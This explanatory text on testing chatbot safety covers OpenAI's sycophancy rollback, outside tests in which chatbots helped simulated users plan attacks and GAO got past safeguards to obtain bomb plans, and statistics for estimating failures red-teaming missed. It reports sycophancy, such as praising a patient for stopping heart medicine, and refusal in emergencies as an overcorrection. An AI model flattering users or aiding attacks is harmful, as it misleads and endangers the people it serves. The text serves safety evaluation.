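OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused the sycophancy together. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards. OpenAI believes the combination weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of the user made the sycophancy worse. Testing each change separately, or testing the model without memory, could easily have missed this.

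The A/B test had a related weakness because it also counted thumbs-up ratings. A model trained partly on users' approval will tend to score well on a test that measures approval, whether or not its advice is good.

Averages can also hide harm to a small group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 conversation in 200 involves someone in distress, and that an update raises the rate of harmful advice in those conversations from 2% to 20%. Out of 10,000 conversations in an A/B test, 50 involve someone in distress, and the number with harmful advice rises from 1 to 10. The average rating would hardly change, and might rise if everyone else liked the new tone. A reviewer who read 100 conversations at random would have about a 10% chance of seeing any of the ten, while one who read the 50 conversations with people in distress would see all of them.

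OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and spent the next two days monitoring early use and user feedback. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began returning to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. For a short time, people were using the same model with different instructions, so a test run on Saturday would have covered a different product from the one they had on Monday morning.

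OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said it would treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results looked good. It proposed an optional early-testing phase for users who want to give feedback, and promised to announce even subtle updates.

These promises came from the company that made the mistake, and its account includes no estimate of how many people got bad advice. The company did report that many more people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. A test suite that once suited ChatGPT's users could therefore have become out of date without any change to the product.

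### Tests by outside organisations

People outside the company can usually test only the finished product. They see what users see, but they can't control which version they get or find out which filter stopped a response.

From November to December 2025, CNN and CCDH tested ten popular chatbots using accounts for 13-year-olds in the US and Ireland. The simulated users were planning school shootings, political assassinations and bombings of synagogues. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports more than 700 responses in total. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the chatbots gave "actionable assistance" about 75% of the time and discouraged violence 12% of the time.

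Those averages combine chatbots that behaved very differently. Claude discouraged violence in 76% of cases, so if all ten chatbots count equally, the other nine did so about 5% of the time on average. Perplexity helped in 100% of responses and Meta AI in 97%. The gap between those two is about two responses out of roughly 70 per chatbot, which could easily be chance.

The rates also depend on what counts as help. For example, ChatGPT offered campus maps to a user who asked about school violence. A campus map is public and brings an attacker only slightly closer to causing harm, so it might score low under Scale AI's method. Offering it could still violate the MLCommons rules, because the user had shown malicious intent.

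The journalist Tom Quinn reports that CCDH also sent 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse to both GPT-5 and GPT-4o. GPT-5 gave 63 harmful responses (53%) and GPT-4o gave 52 (43%). If the responses are independent, two equally safe models would show a gap at least this large about 15% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that GPT-5 was worse.

CCDH's November 2026 report on ChatGPT, *Safety Not Found*, tested protections OpenAI had promised for children. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) says 41% of responses to simulated children were harmful, rising to 82% when the researchers used simple workarounds. ChatGPT also failed to alert parents in almost every case where a child seemed in crisis. Testing the model alone could not have found that failure, because the alerts are a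 feature of the app.

The 41% is closer to what a child might get without trying to defeat the protections, although CCDH still chose the topics. The 82% is closer to what a persistent child could get. Both figures are hard to assess because Newsroom America gives no sample size or scoring rule. The fall from 53% in the 2025 test to 41% does not show that ChatGPT improved, because the 53% came from the API.

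In spring 2026, staff at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested the four most-used platforms, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they randomly assigned each platform to one of two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties or an attack on the electrical grid. They then tried to get a plan for that attack from the platform.

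Safeguards were triggered on all four platforms, which refused, removed information or suspended the account. The investigators got past the safeguards every time, and each platform produced a plan in less than 12 hours. GAO checked the plans through research, site visits and interviews with experts, including a fire department's bomb squad commander, and judged all four good enough to use. The plans contained errors, though. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, mentions roads in the wrong place and high walls that would have hidden the targets.

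This is close to output-side testing, because the investigators started from a harmful result and tried different requests until they got it. Such a test shows whether the result is possible much better than it shows how often it happens. The results can't be used to rank the four platforms, because each was tested only once, as ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) notes, and GAO did not reveal which platform produced which plan.

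One company's count of its responses shows why evaluators should judge the combined result. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), GAO discussed more than 300 of its prompts with that company. The company's representatives said that about a third drew benign answers, a third drew refusals and a third drew redirections to something less harmful. Those three groups account for nearly all the responses, yet GAO obtained an attack plan from every platform. The rounded figures may leave out a few harmful answers, or the plan may have come partly from answers that looked benign on their own. Either way, scoring each response separately could give an attack success rate near zero even though the attacker succeeded.

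The companies did not deny that people can extract dangerous information. Anthropic took the finding seriously but said it couldn't verify it, and it objected to the comparison between models. Google said GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that work remained. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it was working to improve safety with each release. It also said GAO's paid US account had a "lower risk profile" and different moderation rules, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026). If so, the results may not apply to free accounts, which is another reason to record the account type in any test.

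The companies also objected that there was no control group to show what someone could find with a search engine. This is a fair criticism of any claim about added risk. GAO accepts that the information wasn't new, but says the platforms turned it into workable plans in hours instead of weeks or months. A control group of similar people with the same goal and deadline but only a search engine would have tested that claim. A control group would matter less for the hospital, where a dangerous dose is a failure even if the patient could have found the same wrong figure online.

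### Sampling real conversations after release

All of these tests rely on invented requests. Once patients are using the assistant, the hospital can also examine what they ask and how it answers. It can start with flagged conversations and complaints, but these aren't enough, because a patient who is falsely reassured may see no reason to complain.

Suppose patients have 40,000 conversations with a hospital's chatbot in a month. The filters flag 200, and patients complain about another 50. Reviewers read all 250 and find that 60 contain a harmful response. They also read 1,000 of the other 39,750, chosen at random, and find 2 that do. At that rate, about 80 of the 39,750 are harmful, so more than half of the estimated 140 harmful conversations led to neither a flag nor a complaint. This estimate is very rough because it relies on two cases, but the hospital couldn't have made one without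 the random sample.

Reviewers may want to read more of the conversations where mistakes are most dangerous, such as those about children or medicines. They can still estimate the overall total if they record each conversation's chance of selection, π:

estimated harmful conversations = Σ 1/π, over the harmful conversations found

A harmful conversation about medicines that had a 1-in-4 chance of being selected counts as 4 harmful conversations, and one from the general sample that had a 1-in-40 chance counts as 40.

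The hospital also has to decide what to sample. Reviewers can read single responses quickly, but they miss harm that builds up over a conversation. A random sample of conversations overrepresents frequent users, since a patient with 30 conversations is about 30 times as likely to appear as a patient with one. To estimate how many patients received harmful advice, the hospital should sample patients and read all of their conversations.

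Reviews are most useful just after a change to the model, system prompt, filters or documents, and a gradual release limits how many patients are harmed before reviewers find a problem. Suppose the hospital has about 1,300 conversations a day, and an update causes harm in 1 in 2,000. If all patients get the update at once and reviewers read 130 conversations a day, they will find a case about every 15 days, by which time about 10 patients will have received a harmful response. If only a tenth of patients get the update, reviewers can read all 130 of their conversations each day and will find a case just as quickly, but only about one patient will have been affected.

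### Privacy limits

Patients' messages contain some of their most private information, so the hospital should tell them about the reviews, let few people read the conversations and delete the copies on a fixed date. It can also remove names and addresses, but removing too much makes the reviews unreliable. If it removes a child's age, for example, a dangerous dose may look normal.

An automated judge can reduce how much people have to read. The hospital could run it on its own computers and keep only the verdicts, though people would still need to read a small sample to measure its errors.

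Some patients will refuse to have their conversations examined. Suppose 20% opt out, and they receive harmful responses three times as often as the others because they ask about more sensitive subjects. If the rate among the others is 0.10%, the true overall rate is 0.14%, but sampling more conversations from the patients who agreed would still give an estimate of about 0.10%. An early trial that relies on volunteers has the same problem. The hospital should report the share of conversations it couldn't examine, and write tests for the subjects most likely to be missing.

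### Reusing conversations as tests

Real conversations also make good test material. OpenAI's comparison of refusal training and safe completions, for example, used anonymised prompts from ChatGPT. The hospital could give the new version of the assistant a saved conversation that ends with one of the patient's messages, then judge several of its responses.

When testers replay a saved patient conversation on a new version of the product, they shouldn't send the patient's later messages automatically, because the patient wrote them in reply to the old version. If the new version asks how old the child is and the next saved message is "thanks, I'll do that", the rest of the conversation makes no sense. A person or another model can play the patient from that point, though the later messages are then partly invented.

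Even to test a single response, testers have to restore the memory, documents and tool results that the assistant had in the original conversation. The earlier replies in that conversation also come from the old version. If the new version would have given safer replies from the start, the test may make it look worse than it is.

### Turning an incident into a family of tests

Incidents can be the most valuable source of new tests if somebody reads the reports. In *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, CCDH describes using the account of a simulated 13-year-old in Dublin to submit 20 reports of harmful content through OpenAI's European reporting form for ChatGPT. CCDH says 19 received no response. A missing reply doesn't prove that nobody read the report, but it gives the user little reason to send another. The hospital can check its own reporting system by submitting a few test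 reports and timing the response.

Suppose a real report arrives about a patient who was angry with their doctor and told the assistant that they wanted to stop taking their heart medicine. The assistant praised them for trusting their instincts. The hospital might handle the report like this:

1. Check whether the patient needs help now.
2. Save the conversation with the versions of the model, system prompt, filters and documents.
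3. Send the same request again, perhaps 200 times, to estimate how often the failure happens.
4. Describe the forbidden response in general terms, here as encouraging a patient to stop a prescribed medicine without medical advice.
5. Write variations that could lead to the same response, along with some in which a similar answer would be right.
6. Set some of the variations aside before anyone starts on a fix.

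Each variation should change one thing at first, so that testers can tell what matters:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| The medicine | An antidepressant, insulin or a blood thinner |
| The reason | Side effects, cost, feeling better or a relative's advice |
| The mood | Calm, frightened or grateful |
| The form | A direct question, a passing remark or the tenth message in a conversation |
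| The person | A carer, a teenager or someone writing in Spanish |
| The product | With and without memory, and with different leaflets |
| The right answer | A patient who may be having a severe allergic reaction and should stop the medicine and get urgent help |

Three medicines, four reasons, three moods and three forms already make 108 combinations. Testers could start with the 13 variations that each change one thing, then draw more samples from combinations of the changes that cause the most failures.

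The variations set aside help show whether a fix works beyond the examples its developers saw. But a new search can still find failures, as it did with the retrained model in Rainbow Teaming, so the hospital should search again after the fix and keep both the old and new tests for every later update.

The family of tests should include the allergic reaction because developers can overcorrect. An assistant that has learned never to support stopping a medicine would pass every other test in the table, but might tell this patient to take the next dose.

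## Estimating and reporting what the tests missed

Suppose the hospital corrects the bad advice about heart medicine, then reviews 3,000 new conversations chosen at random and finds nothing harmful. The assistant could still be giving harmful responses in about 1,000 of every million conversations.

### What a clean result rules out

As with repeated samples of one request, n independent conversations are all safe with probability (1 − p)^n, where p is now the share of conversations that contain a harmful response. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

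p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If n independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the *rule of three*. If the true failure rate were above that bound, n tests would produce no failures less than 5% of the time.

| Conversations, all safe | 95% upper bound | Failures per million at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 29,500 |
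| 520 | 0.57% | 5,700 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The last column gives the largest number of failures reasonably consistent with the test results. It is not a forecast, and the true number could be zero.

Kaur calculates that a model with a true harm rate of 0.1% would give no harmful responses to AdvBench's 520 prompts 59% of the time. But Kaur argues against dismissing clean results, because ruling out a harm rate of 1% takes only 299 safe responses, which most public suites could provide. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000, so evaluators need other kinds of evidence for very rare harms.

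Doctors use the same rule for complications that have not happened yet. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes a similar problem in reliability engineering, where the simplest estimate assigns zero probability to any fault that nobody has seen.

The method also works on language models. *Lumos* (2025) describes a test in which a program builds 1,000 three-turn conversations by moving at random between related questions. Finding no failures would put the failure rate below about 0.3%, but only for conversations built that way. As Kaur points out, a test on one mix of requests gives no upper limit on the failure rate for another mix unless something links the two.

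The bound also depends on what share of harmful responses the judge finds. If it finds 79%, as in the hospital's earlier check, the bound after 3,000 clean conversations rises from 0.10% to 0.13%. If it finds only 20%, the bound rises to 0.50%.

A clean result on single attempts is weaker evidence about a persistent user, who can build on partial successes. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) models an AI agent that has to pass four milestones to complete a dangerous task. In its example, the agent fails all ten tests of each milestone. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the testers can be 97.5% confident that its chance of finishing within 169 attempts is at most 1%. If the agent keeps its progress, the same results support that claim for only 10 attempts.

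### The chance of a new kind of failure

Red teams usually do find failures, and then want to know how many other kinds they have missed. A method from wartime codebreaking, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, can help. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next session shows a new type of failure is

(number of types seen exactly once) / (number of sessions)

Suppose the hospital's testers hold 400 sessions, each a single conversation, and 40 of them end in a harmful response. The testers sort these 40 responses into 20 types. Twelve types appear once, five appear twice and three appear six times. The estimated chance that the next session produces a new type is 12/400, or 3%, so the team can expect to need about 33 more sessions to find one.

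This works because any one of the 400 sessions can be treated as the next session after the other 399. In 12 cases, it would show a type that the others had not. The number of types seen only once is therefore a guide to how likely a new session is to show an unseen type.

The estimate is rough because there are so few sessions. A formula in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (Skorski, 2021) gives a typical error of about 1.2 percentage points here, so the true chance could easily be anywhere from 1% to 5%.

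The number of missing types is a separate question. Ecologists often estimate it as

(types seen once)² / (2 × types seen twice)

which gives 144/10, or about 14. The hospital may therefore have found only 20 of about 34 types, even though the other 14 together would appear in just 3% of sessions. This formula tends to give too low a number when many types are very rare.

If no type appears exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate is zero, which is too optimistic. After 400 sessions with no failures, the hospital should use the rule of three instead, which gives an upper bound of 0.75%.

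### From insects to software to users

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought these estimates into software testing. A *fuzzer*, a program that tests software by generating huge numbers of random inputs, will miss many rare behaviours, just as an ecologist collecting insects in a rainforest will miss many rare species. Böhme treats each path that an input can take through the code as a species.

In one example, a fuzzer tested a library that reads image files. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours it was about 0.8 in a million. The fuzzer had found no crashes, and any crash would have counted as a new path, so these figures were also upper limits on the chance that the next input would cause a crash.

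Testers of language models could copy this by sorting safe responses into types too. Their estimate would then be above zero even if they found no failures, but it would probably be very loose, because most new types of response are harmless.

Böhme's figures apply only to inputs that the fuzzer can generate. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, July 2026) applies the same formula to users, treating each report from a trial as a random user's encounter with a defect. The result estimates the chance that a user will meet a defect that the trial missed. This is closer to what a hospital needs to know, because ten faults in an obscure menu may affect fewer people than one on the sign-in screen.

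The title calls the estimate an upper bound, but this is true only on average. The researchers simulated a product with 20 equally common defects. With 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true chance 27.7%. But the estimate reached or exceeded the true chance in only 53% of individual trials, so a company can't treat the result of one small trial as a safe limit.

The method also needs a record of every encounter with a defect. If the hospital's staff merge duplicate reports, each defect appears only once and the estimate is 100%, however much the tests missed.

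The researchers tested their bound only on simulated data, and Böhme tested ordinary software. Nobody seems to have published a test of either method on harmful responses from a language model. There are several related uses:

- Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the same reasoning about training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, they expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong before any further training.
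- *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) estimates how many different meanings a model's answers to a question could have.
- *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) estimates how much a model knows but has not yet shown.
- *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) compares several estimates on 15 answers to one question about oil producers.
- *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) uses the overlap between incomplete logs to estimate what all of them missed, again with synthetic data.

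These uses show that the arithmetic can be applied to language models, but not that it is accurate for red-teaming. The hospital should treat its 3% as a rough guide to whether more testing is worthwhile.

### How grouping changes the answer

The estimate also depends on what the testers count as one type. Here are the same 40 harmful responses, sorted in five ways:

| What counts as one type | Types found | Types seen once | Estimated chance of a new type |
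|---|---|---|---|
| Any harmful response | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Each harm in the output policy | 4 | 1 | 0.25% |
| Each kind of mistake | 20 | 12 | 3% |
| Each kind of mistake, medicine and patient group | 33 | 28 | 7% |
| Each differently worded response | 40 | 40 | 10% |

The bottom figure is the share of sessions that failed. A supplier that wanted a low number could report the second row, and a critic who wanted a high one could report the fourth.

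The hospital should therefore write down its grouping rule before it counts. One sensible rule is to give two responses the same type if a single fix would probably prevent both. Two people can sort the responses separately, and if their estimates differ widely, the hospital should report both.

Long conversations can also inflate the estimate, because one session can show several new types at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which one run of a program adds more than 1,000 new elements and pushes the estimated "probability" above 10. Instead of counting elements seen only once, they count the runs that contain at least one. If the hospital's 12 types had come from nine sessions, its estimate would be 9/400, or about 2.3%.

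### Red-team sessions are not random draws

All these calculations assume that sessions are independent and come from the same population. Red-teamers break that assumption in several ways.

Experts learn from what they see. If an expert sends 100 requests and bases each on the last response, Kaur counts them as one trial. Fuzzers that learn from their results raise the same issue. Böhme's early tests suggested that the estimates still worked fairly well for these fuzzers, but *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) later found that the standard estimates "systematically and substantially" understate the risk, which could lead an engineer to stop testing far too early. The estimates are too low because a fuzzer that learns becomes more likely to find a given error over time.

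Testers also copy one another. If one tester mentions a new failure and a colleague reproduces it, that type has now appeared twice and no longer counts towards the estimate. If this happened with six of the 12 types, the estimate would halve to 1.5%, even though the product had not changed.

Testers' instructions also affect what they find, so a team asked to look for unsafe doses will rarely come across a privacy failure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low.

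For all these reasons, the 3% is at best the chance that this team will see something new in its next session. To estimate the same chance for patients, the hospital would need conversations from a trial with patients.

Even a fixed list of requests may contain less independent evidence than its length suggests. If a list has m similar requests for each template, and ρ is the correlation between their results, Kaur divides the number of requests by

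1 + (m − 1) × ρ

For 3,000 conversations, 25 from each of 120 templates, with a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The test is equivalent to about 880 independent conversations, and the upper bound after a clean result rises from 0.10% to about 0.34%. This is only an approximation. Testers can't measure the correlation from a test without failures, so they have to take it from an earlier test.

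Judge errors can raise or lower the Good–Turing estimate. The judge may miss every example of a type, or count a false alarm as a new type. The hospital has only 12 types that appeared once, so a pharmacist can check all 12 responses in about an hour. If three are false alarms, the estimate falls to about 2.3%.

A better way to learn what a red team misses is to run the whole search on a model known to have the problem and measure how often the search succeeds, as Kaur recommends. The hospital could plant an outdated leaflet in some copies of its assistant and have different testers examine each copy. Suppose they report a fault in 90% of the copies with the bad leaflet and 10% of those without it. A clean report is then nine times as likely for a good copy as for a bad one. If they instead report faults in 85% of the good copies, a clean report is only one and a half times as likely for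 a good copy, so it is weak evidence that the copy is good. Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, so this test probably overstates the red team's success rate a little.

### What a coverage table shows and hides

Most red teams report coverage with a list or table of harms. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes their main aim as a full view of a system's "harm surface", which they organise with lists of risks and attacks. For the hospital's 400 sessions, such a table might show the number of failures out of the number of sessions:

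| | Ordinary question | Several turns | Fiction | In Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe dose | 6 of 60 | 9 of 40 | 2 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| False reassurance | 5 of 60 | 6 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Another patient's details | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Refusal in an emergency | 2 of 30 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 10 | Not tested |

The 3% estimate doesn't show that nobody tested emergencies in Spanish. It also doesn't show how severe the failures are, because it counts an answer with a fatal dose the same as one with a missing caution.

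But the table makes weak evidence look strong. Ten safe sessions in a cell give a 95% upper bound of 26%, so a cell with "0 of 10" could still have a true failure rate of one in four. Five cells in the table have no failures, and to be 95% confident about all five bounds at once, the hospital would have to raise the bound for ten sessions to about 37%.

The table also doesn't show how many types of failure each cell contains. The nine unsafe doses in multi-turn conversations could come from one fault or from nine. Forms of request without a column, such as photos of medicine labels, don't appear.

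A single coverage score leaves out even more. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports how many of six threat categories the search triggered, along with five other measures. The hospital would get four out of four on a score like that, even though its testers found only one privacy failure and never tried an emergency in Spanish.

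### A coverage statement

Readers can interpret these numbers only if evaluators explain how they got them. Kaur looked at nine public documents from AI developers and found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both failures and trials. None of the documents gave the information needed to judge how independent the trials were.

One of Kaur's examples is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response that the judge considered more harmful than a standard refusal. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful ones. Readers therefore can't calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience than the share of prompts.

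Kaur proposes a template with 22 entries. A hospital could start with a shorter statement, like this one for a fictional assistant called Linden:

| Item | Coverage statement for Linden |
|---|---|
| Product | Version 4.1 in the web app, on adult accounts with memory on. System prompt of 3 November and leaflets of 1 November. |
| Harms looked for | Unsafe advice about medicines, false reassurance, disclosure of another patient's details, and refusal in an emergency. |
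| Source of requests | 10,000 from a trial with volunteer patients, and 50 critical requests from a pharmacist and a nurse. |
| Request forms | Ordinary questions, conversations of up to 20 messages, and fiction. |
| Languages | English (85% of requests) and Spanish (15%). |
| Samples per request | One for each trial request and 100 for each critical request, plus 500 more for the ten most worrying. |
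| Judge error | The judge finds about 79% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 1.2% of safe ones. Staff labelled 1,000 responses to check this. |
| Main result | About 2.3% of responses to the trial requests were harmful, after correction for judge error. |
| Critical example | None of the first 100 responses to the question about a toddler and sleeping pills was harmful. A nurse read them all. The upper bound is 3%. |
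| Red-teaming | 400 sessions found 20 types of failure, 12 of them once. The estimated chance of a new type is 3%, or 0.25% to 7% with other groupings. The testers shared their findings, so the true chance may be higher. |
| Not tested | Photos and files, other languages, accounts for under-18s, longer conversations, and emergencies in Spanish. The 20% of patients who declined to take part may ask different questions. |

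The upper bound for the sleeping-pills question applies only to that exact wording, and the whole statement applies only to version 4.1 with those settings. *ARES* (2026) describes a red-teaming system whose discovery rate fell from 63.5% to 4.3% after its developers repaired the model, so figures from before the repair would have been badly out of date. Changes can also make the product less safe. If Linden's filter blocks every message with the word "overdose", testers can't see how the model would answer those messages, so removing the filter could expose patients to failures that nobody has counted.

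Zhou (2026) notes in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* that a new model version or an updated set of documents can alter a product's behaviour without any visible change to the software around it. The hospital should require its supplier to announce such updates in advance. After each update, it should mark the statement as out of date until it has repeated the tests.
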